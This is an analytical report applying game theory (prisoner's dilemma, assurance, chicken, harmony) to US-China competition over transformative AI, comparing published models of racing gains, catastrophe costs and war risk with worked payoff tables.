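# How the AI cooperation game may change as capabilities approach transformative levels

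## Which games describe a race for advanced AI, and how can one turn into another?

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Scholars of international relations have long used it to explain why states arm against each other even when both would rather not, and some have recently applied it to the competition between the United States and China over advanced AI. Much of that work is about which game the two countries are in. Whether they will stay in it is a separate question. A government that expects a modest commercial edge from winning faces a different choice from one that expects to dominate its rivals, or to lose control of what it has built.

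Transformative AI here means AI that can change the economy or the military balance on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many authors instead write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work that matters to an economy or a military. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Transformative AI need not give anyone a decisive advantage, since two countries that reached it within weeks of each other might both become stronger without either becoming dominant.

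Experts disagree about how near such systems are. Abraham and colleagues observe that companies are explicitly trying to build AGI while its timeline is still debated, and their model gives AGI a chance of arriving in each round of play but no date. In June 2026, Root still wrote of AGI's "possible emergence" in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*.

### Players, payoffs and the four outcomes

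Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, define a game as any situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of more than one actor. These actors are called players. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about, such as safety, wealth and power. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for either player, and both may prefer another outcome that neither can reach alone.

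In the simplest models of the AI race, each country can either race, developing as fast as possible at the expense of safety, or restrain itself, developing more slowly and safely. From the point of view of the United States, for example, the four possible outcomes are both restrain, race alone (China holds back), restrain alone (China races), and both race.

Governments sometimes reason this way. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes part of a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum ranks three cases (Britain builds, Russia builds, both build) and favours building. It omits the fourth case, in which neither side builds, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

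### Changing one payoff at a time

Suppose each country values racing alone at 8, mutual restraint at 6, mutual racing at 4 and restraining alone at 2. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order matters if the countries play the game once. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. An asterisk marks an equilibrium.

Table 1. Prisoner's dilemma: race alone > both restrain > both race > restrain alone

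| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| US races | 8, 2 | 4, 4 * |

If China restrains, the United States gets 6 by restraining too and 8 by racing. If China races, the figures are 2 and 4. Racing is better either way, China's reasoning is the same, and so both end up with 4 when both could have had 6. A bare promise to hold back does not help, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word. (The name comes from a story about two suspects under separate questioning. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does.)

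The payoff for racing alone might fall from 8 to 5, with the others unchanged, if a country that races comes to expect a fair chance of losing control of its own system.

Table 2. Assurance game: both restrain > race alone > both race > restrain alone

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 6, 6 * | 2, 5 |
| US races | 5, 2 | 4, 4 * |

Neither side now gains by racing while the other restrains, since it would get 5 instead of 6. But restraining while the other races is still the worst result, so mutual racing remains a second equilibrium. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If *q* is the probability that China restrains, the United States does better to restrain when 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 5*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above two-thirds. If both governments want mutual restraint but each is only 60 per cent sure that the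 other will restrain, both will race.

This game is also called the stag hunt or trust dilemma. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others go hungry. According to Jervis, a state in the stag hunt has only defensive reasons to defect, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it also has offensive ones.

Starting again from Table 1, we can instead lower the payoff for mutual racing from 4 to 0 and keep the payoff for racing alone at 8. This assumes that two rushed, closely matched programmes are likely to end in an accident or a war.

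Table 3. Chicken: race alone > both restrain > restrain alone > both race

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 6, 6 | 2, 8 * |
| US races | 8, 2 * | 0, 0 |

Each side still wants to race if the other yields, but would now rather yield than have both race. This game is called Chicken, after the dare in which two drivers head straight at each other. It has two equilibria in which one country races and the other yields, and each country prefers the one in which it races. In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random. According to O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990), the peace activist Bertrand Russell used the dare as an analogy for the arms race in 1957, and Anatol Rapoport, also a peace activist, wrote it as a two-by-two table in 1965.

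The same ranking also results if mutual racing stays at 4 and the payoff for restraining alone rises from 2 to 5. A country that thinks it would find second place tolerable is therefore playing chicken, but it has much less to fear from mutual racing.

Finally, make both of the earlier cuts at once.

Table 4. Harmony: both restrain > race alone > restrain alone > both race

| | China restrains | China races |
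|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 6, 6 * | 2, 5 |
| US races | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

Restraint is now the better choice whatever the other side does, and the two countries hardly need a treaty. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of governments of convinced free traders, each of which would keep its markets open even if the others closed theirs. He defines harmony slightly differently, as the case where a state would rather restrain alone than race alone, but the practical meaning is the same.

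Which game a country is in depends on what it prefers to do if its rival restrains itself and what it prefers to do if its rival races. A country that would race in both cases is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that would restrain itself in both is in harmony. A country that would copy its rival is in an assurance game, and one that would do the opposite is in chicken.

All of this assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. If the value of mutual racing in Table 1 rises from 4 to 7, that assumption fails and the game becomes deadlock, where there is nothing to negotiate about. Oye relays a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts who see conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why two states missed a chance to cooperate.

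The two countries may also have different payoffs. If the United States has those in Table 1 and China has those in Table 2, the United States races whatever China does. China would have matched American restraint, but it sees that the United States will race, so it races too. The outcome is the same as in Table 1, and an observer who looked only at behaviour could not tell that China had been willing to stop if the United States did.

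### Where the idea comes from

Scholars used these payoff tables during the Cold War. Glenn Snyder discussed prisoner's dilemma and chicken as models of international politics in a 1971 article, which Zagare and Slantchev cite among the works that made chicken prominent in the study of conflict between states. Jervis then examined how each payoff affects the security dilemma, in which many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely if mutual restraint brings more benefit, if being exploited does less harm, if exploiting the other side brings less gain, if mutual defection does more harm, or if each side grows more confident that the other will cooperate. But he also noted that if mutual defection becomes so harmful that it is the worst outcome for both, the game becomes chicken, and each side then has a reason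 to convince the other that it will not back down.

Oye stated the general rule that a change in how much players value outcomes can move them from one class of game to another. Drawing on Jervis, he described how a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt when the gains from cooperation rise relative to the gains from exploitation. Jervis had linked this change to whether military technology favours attack or defence.

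*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, applied the rule to AI. Each country's payoff is the benefit it expects from AI minus the harm it expects. The benefit is the perceived chance of building a beneficial system, times its perceived value, times the share the country would get under any agreement. The harm is the perceived chance of a harmful system times the perceived damage, which falls on both countries equally. Different estimates of these quantities produce different games. In the essay's example of a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is worth about 2.5 to each country. In its example of chicken, where both countries put the odds of good and bad AI at fifty-fifty, mutual defection is worth −4 to each.

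The essay's stag hunt is actually a harmony game by the definitions above, because each country should cooperate whatever the other does. If the second country defects, for example, the first gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting. The error probably arises because the essay adds a separate chance of catastrophe for each country that defects, so joining a race that has already begun can leave even the joiner worse off. Whether fear of the rival is still a reason to race depends on whether this is a fair picture of AI development.

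### Stakes, beliefs and time

The real stakes can change as AI becomes more powerful. The prize for getting there first may grow, which makes racing alone more attractive and restraining alone more painful. The damage from a failure may grow too, which lowers the payoff of every outcome in which somebody races. These effects push in opposite directions, and authors who start from similar premises disagree about the net result. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. This would seem to favour racing, but they argue that it also raises the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy so much that the game is a trust dilemma. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He finds that "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a preemptive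 strike each make the rivalry worse, but that conditions for cooperation could appear once he adds existential risks that accumulate. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the game can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, depending on whether the expected gain from racing against a restrained rival exceeds the shared loss from a catastrophe.

One game can turn into another without any change in the technology, because governments act on the payoffs they believe they face. When American officials argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters held that if the Russians got there first "catastrophe becomes all but certain". In Jervis's account, the two sides disagreed about a single payoff, the one for holding back when the other side does not. Oye cites work by Ernst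 Haas and colleagues suggesting that a shared understanding of what a technology does may have turned some prisoner's dilemmas into harmony. He also mentions that American negotiators in SALT I, the first US-Soviet talks on limiting strategic nuclear arms, tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction.

In an assurance game, beliefs about the rival determine which of the two equilibria the players reach, without changing the payoffs. A credible inspection report could move a government's belief past the two-thirds threshold in Table 2. But optimism can also be dangerous. Jervis gives the example of the British in the 1930s, who believed Hitler had limited grievances and followed a policy that would have been appropriate if they had been right.

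The time left can also shorten. Suppose two countries play the game in Table 1 repeatedly, and each will respond to a defection by racing in every later round. A country that races now gains 2 in this round but loses 2 in every later one. Restraint is the better choice when many rounds remain, even in a prisoner's dilemma, but in the last round racing brings only the gain. The effect of future rounds on present choices is called the shadow of the future, and a finish line shortens it. Two governments that had restrained themselves for years could therefore start to race even if the stakes in each round, and both sides' beliefs about them, stayed the same. An outsider would see the same behaviour if the prize had grown, but the remedy would be different, because new evidence about the dangers of AI does not add rounds to the game.

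## As AI grows more capable, which rises faster: the prize for winning or the cost of catastrophe?

For now, we set aside the dwindling number of rounds and suppose that the United States and China choose only once. The simplest model for weighing the gain from racing against the danger it creates comes from Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation.

### The racing gain and the shared cost

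In this model, exactly one country develops AGI first. It receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives a smaller payoff, *B*, so the prize gap is *A* − *B*. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country's chance falls to *x*, which lies between zero and a half. If either races, both lose *c*, the catastrophe cost. This is an expected loss, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 200 counts the same as a certain loss of 20.

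If China holds back, the United States can raise its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x* by racing, an increase of 0.5 − *x*. That increase times the prize gap is the racing gain, *G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). But racing also brings on a cost of *c* that nobody would bear if both countries held back. The United States should therefore race if *G* is greater than *c* and hold back if *G* is less than *c*.

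Now suppose China races. The United States then bears *c* whatever it does. Racing too raises its chance of being first from *x* to 0.5, the same increase as before, without adding to the danger. So it should race, however large *c* is.

The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if *G* exceeds *c*, because racing is better whatever the other country does. If *c* exceeds *G*, it is an assurance game, because each country does best to copy the other. In the path below, *x* is 0.3, so being the only one to race adds 20 percentage points to a country's chance of being first.

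Table 5. One possible path through the RAND model, with *x* = 0.3

| Prize gap | *c* | *G* = 0.2 × prize gap | Game | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed for restraint to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | Assurance game | above 40 per cent |
| 50 | 4 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma | no level is enough |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | Assurance game | above 50 per cent |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that greater danger alone does not produce restraint. From the first row to the second, the cost of catastrophe quadruples, but the game gets worse because the prize gap grows 25-fold. With *x* at 0.3, the game changes once *c* exceeds one-fifth of the prize gap. If speed mattered more and *x* were 0.1, the threshold would be two-fifths.

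The last column shows how likely a rival's restraint must be before a country does better by holding back. A country that holds back gives up the racing gain, *G*, whatever its rival does, but avoids the shared cost, *c*, only if the rival also holds back. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, restraint is the better choice when *qc* is greater than *G*, or when *q* is greater than *G*/*c*. In the third row this threshold is one half, so a government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 40 per cent will race, even though *c* is twice *G* and it would much prefer that both sides stopped. To bring the threshold down to 10 per cent, *c* would have to reach 100.

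Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless programme is as dangerous as two. This is why, in their model, a rival's racing is always reason enough to race too, and why harmony and chicken appear only under parameter values that they consider unrealistic for AGI. They list this among the assumptions that later work could change, along with the assumption that *c* does not depend on the size of the prize.

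### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the danger as depending on who wins. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely.

Each state in their model either races or pauses. A paused state puts safety first but may still reach superintelligence before its rival, so pausing is restraint in the sense used so far, not a permanent halt. Winning safely is worth 1, and if the winner takes all, the loser gets nothing. A winner that paused is certain to keep control of its system, while a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control (a safety level of 0.85). If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of *C*, measured in units of a safe win, so a *C* of 2 means that losing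 control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

A further input, which the authors call technological uncertainty, sets how far speed and existing strength decide the winner. At a value of 0.1, a state that races alone against an equal wins about 82 per cent of the time. The paper gives formulas for the thresholds, and for two equal states they work out as follows:

- Below a *C* of about 1.6, both race (the authors call this world Preemption).
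- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to (Trust).
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

If both states pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, so a pause is worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is also about 0.5 at the lower threshold, where *C* is 1.6.

The upper threshold is so much higher because a second state adds little danger by joining a race. If one state races and the other pauses, the overall chance of losing control is about 12 per cent; if both race, it is 15 per cent. Joining also raises the second state's chance of winning from 18 to 50 per cent, so the extra 3 points of risk outweigh that gain only if loss of control is extremely bad. In the RAND model, joining adds no danger, so no value of *c* is high enough to outweigh the gain.

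A state in the Trust world also needs less confidence in its rival as *C* rises. When *C* is 5, about 20 per cent is enough.

The fourth world, Subversion, exists only when one state is ahead. Suppose *C* is 2 and the capability gap is 0.2, which gives the leader an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If both pause, the laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning. Racing while the leader pauses raises this to 38 per cent but brings a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader knows the laggard will race and still pauses. Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent, but it also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 6 per cent, because the leader is more likely to win and so its choice of safety level matters most. The laggard has little to lose and much to gain from racing, while the leader is in the opposite position. On these assumptions,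 the leader pauses and the laggard races when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Above 3.6 both pause, and neither has to trust the other, since the leader would pause anyway.

Changing the other inputs moves the thresholds a long way.

Table 6. Thresholds for two equal states in the Roussel model

| Setting | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause regardless if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
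| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, uncertainty 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, uncertainty 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A larger prize for the winner makes racing more likely, as in the RAND model. So does greater certainty. If states learn more about what superintelligence requires as they get closer to it, uncertainty should fall, and *C* would have to rise to keep the game unchanged. When uncertainty falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the level of *C* at which states can safely rely on restraint without trust quadruples.

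The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control. Those respondents were judging advanced AI in general, but Roussel and colleagues use the figure as the risk of racing and assume that a pause removes all of it. If a pause removed only a third of the danger for the same loss of speed, states would have much less reason to choose it.

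### Does the prize grow?

Transformative AI could be enormously valuable without being worth much more to the country that gets it first than to the country that gets it second. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but these estimates don't measure this prize gap. If the second country gets the same technology a year later and shares in most of the benefits, the gap may be small. Racing becomes more attractive only if that gap grows.

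Automated AI research is the most common reason to expect the prize for winning to rise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. It says the early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineers rely on coding agents. In such a loop, the leader could stay the same number of months ahead while its lead in capability grew. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner takes this view in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which says that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

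Expert opinion gives this some support. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. They also cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

Automation might also change which resources matter. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that AI agents' attempts at a hard scientific problem are so cheap that they are worth making even if each is far less likely to succeed than a good human team. Strategic advantage could then depend less on rare experts and more on computing power, which would favour the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts American computing infrastructure for AI at about ten times China's, and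 private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion against $9.3 billion. Yet it argues that these resources have not produced a lasting lead, partly because efficiency gains have made it cheaper to catch up. That is the best evidence so far against a widening gap, but it comes from a time when people still did most of the research.

The second reason is military. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would weaken the threat of nuclear retaliation. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that such efforts could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

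Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would require a very fast leap in capability, since otherwise rivals would keep pace or see the danger coming and interfere. The leap would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions for the sake of argument, without claiming that either is likely.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that winning a race may not bring this kind of dominance. Dominance may require a very large lead, such as being at level 30 while the rival is at level 15, whereas advocates of racing seem to imagine that some level of AI gives its owner power over everyone with anything weaker. Such a lead would be hard to get. The leader has to find each advance for itself, while a follower can copy, for instance by training its own system on the leader's outputs. States can also steal models.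 On a scale of five security levels, the paper puts AI companies at two or three, and only the fifth would keep out a determined and well-funded state. A rival that saw itself losing could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Military strength may also depend mostly on manufacturing large numbers of weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other parts of AI.

They express the argument as a change in payoffs, starting from a prisoner's dilemma with 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. The dangers of a race lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, but the order of the payoffs stays the same, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The doubts about dominance then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

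This is true only in the strict sense. A country with these payoffs gains nothing by racing against a restrained rival, but it loses by holding back against a racing one, so any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. The paper warns against reading much into the exact numbers. If racing alone were worth 2.5, the game would be an assurance game, and restraint would be the better choice for a country more than two-thirds confident that its rival would also hold back. The paper's case therefore depends on whether the doubts about the prize are strong enough to make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, and it does not try to quantify those doubts.

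Governments may act as if winning would bring a decisive advantage even if it would not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the technical possibility of such an advantage "deeply uncertain" but notes that foreign governments might still be worried enough about it to fear for their country's survival.

### Does the danger grow?

Loss of control should become more harmful as AI improves, because a more capable system can do more damage if nobody can stop it. Whether it also becomes more likely depends on how fast safety research moves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the newest systems are no more capable than developers know how to handle. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as much time to learn from each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. Racing also makes it harder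 to stop when a test shows that a system is unsafe, so testing provides less protection.

Advocates of racing argue that it helps safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and those systems can eventually do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing down AI would slow down safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly right. But the argument does not address the other dangers they list, several of which have nothing to do with whether engineers can make a system obey.

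An AI system that does exactly what its users want can help them make a biological weapon or seize power. Better technical safety does little to prevent this kind of misuse. Institutions that might do more, such as legislatures and treaty bodies, take time to act, and a race gives them less time.

War is another possible catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes it harder to judge the balance of power, since nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Two states might go to war, each confident of winning, or one might strike early because it feared falling behind. AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and some might hand part of the decision to machines. Iran has already targeted data centres with drones, which Clancy and Naugle (2026) cite in *AI Sovereignty* as an example of direct action against another country's AI.

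Some of these effects could go the other way. Rendall and colleagues allow that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements and make leaders less prone to misperception. The shared cost could therefore rise for a while and then fall, if the tools for managing AI improved faster than AI itself.

### A decisive prize brings danger with it

Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage is a reason for war. A state would not bomb a data centre to prevent a modest commercial edge, but it might well do so if it expected its rival to dominate it permanently. A larger prize therefore makes racing more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues left this link out of their model, but it is central to Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*.

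If superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other military, a nuclear-armed rival would see a project to build it as a threat to the rival's own existence. The project could avoid a serious risk of war only if the rival did not understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or the rival thought it had a good chance of winning. The paper rejects all three possibilities. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no need to race against it. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs so much energy and construction. And a rival with a good chance of winning would have to be close behind, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety.

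Loss of control follows the same pattern. A system that could defeat the world's militaries would be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control of it. It could give its owner a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew too fast for rivals to respond, and growth that fast would also make it hard for safety research to keep up.

A third danger is that the few people who controlled such a system could overpower their own country's institutions. This danger fits less well into *c* because it falls mainly on the winner. It lowers the value of winning for American citizens who care about democracy, but not necessarily for the officials who would hold the power, and those officials may be the ones deciding.

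Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. (Their table gives this game only if the column player's payoff is listed first in each cell. Under the usual convention, it gives a harmony game.) With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival also restrains is above one in nine. This fits their claim that verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

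The weak point is the step from "the danger rises with the prize" to "the danger outweighs the racing gain". If the prize gap and *c* both doubled, *G* would double too, and neither the game nor the confidence threshold would change. The argument works only if *c* grows faster than the prize gap. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think that *c* is large, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and one of their own examples shows racing to be rational. In that example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction, so it builds, because building halves the chance of the worst outcome. Restraint would become the better choice if an agreement brought the chance of China going ahead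 below 10 per cent.

A lot depends on that comparison between domination and extinction. If *x* is again 0.3, and a safe win counts as 1 and both disasters as 0, then racing against a restrained rival is worth 0.7 times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and mutual restraint is worth 0.5. A government would race unless it thought that racing carried more than a 29 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it instead counted extinction as −10 and left domination at 0, a 2 per cent chance would be enough to stop it. Two governments could agree on every technical question and still be in different games because one of them saw a rival's victory as being as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, would have stopped at a very small risk. Speaking of the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said that it would be better to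 accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

Together with the doubts of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the argument weakens the case for racing, because the race is very dangerous if winning is decisive and there is less to gain if it isn't. I think a government could still consistently support racing if it believed that winning would be decisive and that its own engineers would keep control.

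An unsigned blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), contrasts the race to AGI with overfishing. Overfishing eventually becomes unprofitable because the fish run out, which turns the fishermen's prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The post argues that nothing similar shrinks the prize for AGI, so the game changes only if the racers come to doubt that they can keep control of what they build.

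### If the rival races anyway

Advocates of racing have a better reply than optimism about control, which is that most of the danger will come anyway if China races whatever the United States does. By joining in, the United States adds a little to that danger and greatly reduces the chance that China will dominate it. The RAND model supports this reasoning, since *c* drops out of the comparison once the rival races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) bases its model on the same cancellation.

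Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection and do not claim to refute it for a rival that is certain to race. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. In the terms above, *q* depends partly on what the country does. This cannot happen if both sides choose once and at the same time, so the answer works only if each side can see the other's preparations and has time to respond.

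It also matters whether China is racing now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for this in China's public rhetoric, investment or concentration of resources. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still wrote that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is one firm's plan, but an American official who already suspected a race would probably count it as evidence. Dung is an author of all these papers except Ó hÉigeartaigh's study, so their judgements are not independent.

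Racing behaviour is also weaker evidence about payoffs than it seems. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player, no matter how many people are doing it and calling it a race.

### What nobody has measured

None of the models discussed here estimates its main inputs from data. Nobody knows *x*, the chance that a careful country finishes ahead of a reckless one. Abraham and colleagues assume it is below one half, but they point out that haste could cause minor accidents and a public backlash, which would slow the reckless country down. Nobody has measured the prize gap either, and Abraham and colleagues note that coming second might even be an advantage, since a follower can learn from the leader's efforts.

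The surveys of researchers are the closest thing to a measurement of *c*. They record how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, but a government choosing between racing and restraint needs to know how much racing would raise that likelihood. It would then have to put the harm on the same scale as the prize, which depends on values as much as evidence.

Roussel and colleagues argue that at least the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, polls in which most Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but in the models the cost matters relative to the prize, and the perceived prize has been rising too. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US congressional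 commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

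## When would the race turn into a game of chicken?

In a game of chicken, each country would rather yield than have both race, so the argument that the United States should race because China will race anyway fails.

The one-shot model of Abraham and colleagues cannot produce a game of chicken, because joining a race brings a gain of *G* and leaves the shared cost *c* unchanged. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses different payoffs but cannot produce one either. In its model, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and that system is equally dangerous whether one side builds or both do. A side that stays out while its rival builds therefore gives up an even chance of winning without avoiding any danger.

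### A cost that only a two-sided race brings

Suppose that a race between two countries brings an extra loss, *k*, which neither suffers if only one of them races. This is the expected loss from war, sabotage, and accidents that happen because two rushed programmes push each other on. This report adds *k* to the RAND model, and the numbers below are invented. Abraham and colleagues already count "instability between great powers" in *c*, so any part of it that arises only when both countries race has to move from *c* to *k* to avoid counting it twice.

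If China holds back, *k* does not affect the American decision, and the United States races when *G* exceeds *c*, as before. If China races, joining in adds *G* to the American payoff and subtracts *k*, so the United States joins only when *G* exceeds *k*. The game is therefore chicken when *G* is greater than *c* but less than *k*.

Table 7. Chicken with *G* = 10, *c* = 4 and *k* = 15 (mutual restraint counts as 0)

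| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0, 0 | −14, 6 * |
| US races | 6, −14 * | −19, −19 |

A country that races alone gains 10 and loses 4, which leaves it 6 better off than under mutual restraint. Its rival loses 10, because its chance of winning falls by as much as the racer's rises, and also loses the same 4. If both race, neither gains an edge, and each loses 4 plus *k*, which is 15. Without *k*, each country would lose only 4 from mutual racing, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

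Table 8. How the game depends on the two costs when *G* = 10

| *c* | *k* | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 15 | Chicken |
| 12 | 0 | Assurance game |
| 12 | 15 | Harmony |

The race becomes a game of chicken only if *k* exceeds *G* and *G* exceeds *c*, so the country that joins the race must add more danger than the country that started it. Separate accidents can't do this. If each programme has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on its own, the total risk is 10 per cent with one racer and 19 per cent with two, so the second adds only 9 points. But if a close race makes both countries careless enough to double each programme's risk to 20 per cent, the total is 36 per cent and the second country has added 26 points. War and sabotage could also make *k* larger than *c*, because they arise from the rivalry.

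In a comment under the LessWrong post, its author considers the case where the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe. High levels of danger then produce harmony. That fits the extended model, where separate accidents push *c* above *G* before they push *k* above it, so the game becomes assurance and then harmony, without ever becoming chicken.

Chicken also reverses the effect of trust, because confidence that the rival will hold back becomes a reason to race. With the payoffs in Table 7, the United States expects to do better by racing whenever it puts the chance of Chinese restraint above 5 in 11, or about 45 per cent. An inspection report showing that China is holding back could therefore lead the United States to race, whereas in an assurance game the same report would encourage it to hold back too.

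If each country has to guess what the other will do, one equilibrium is for each to race with a probability of 6 in 11. Both then race about 30 per cent of the time, and each country's expected loss is about 7.6, although neither would lose anything if both held back.

A larger prize can turn chicken back into a prisoner's dilemma. When *x* is 0.3, raising the prize gap from 50 to 80 raises *G* from 10 to 16, just above *k*. A country that yields to a racer now loses 20, but it still loses only 19 if it races too, so both countries race. Each now loses 19, compared with 4 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

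### Would a government really yield?

The race would turn into a game of chicken if governments came to see a shared disaster as worse than domination by a rival. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence will not stop a winner-takes-all race, because states see the loss of sovereignty as the worse outcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expresses the same ranking. A government that truly holds this view is not playing chicken, since it will race whatever its rival does.

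A government that does not hold this view has a reason to pretend it does, because a rival will yield if it believes the pretence. Jervis saw this incentive to look stubborn in chicken. The pretence works best when it is hard to withdraw, for instance when leaders have staked their reputations and enormous sums on winning. Two governments could both do this, each expecting the other to yield, and find that neither can.

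The United States and China show little sign of yielding so far. Tan points out that standard investment theory predicts delay under extreme uncertainty, yet both countries are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma. They would also behave this way in a game of chicken if each thought the other would swerve, or if *k* were still small because neither government yet thought the other's AI programme worth fighting over.

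### Why the danger of war may come late

Katzke and Futerman see the fear of a rival's dominance as a cause of war. That fear should grow as the rival's project advances, and it could lead a country that is behind to attack the leader, even if the leader had no intention of attacking anyone.

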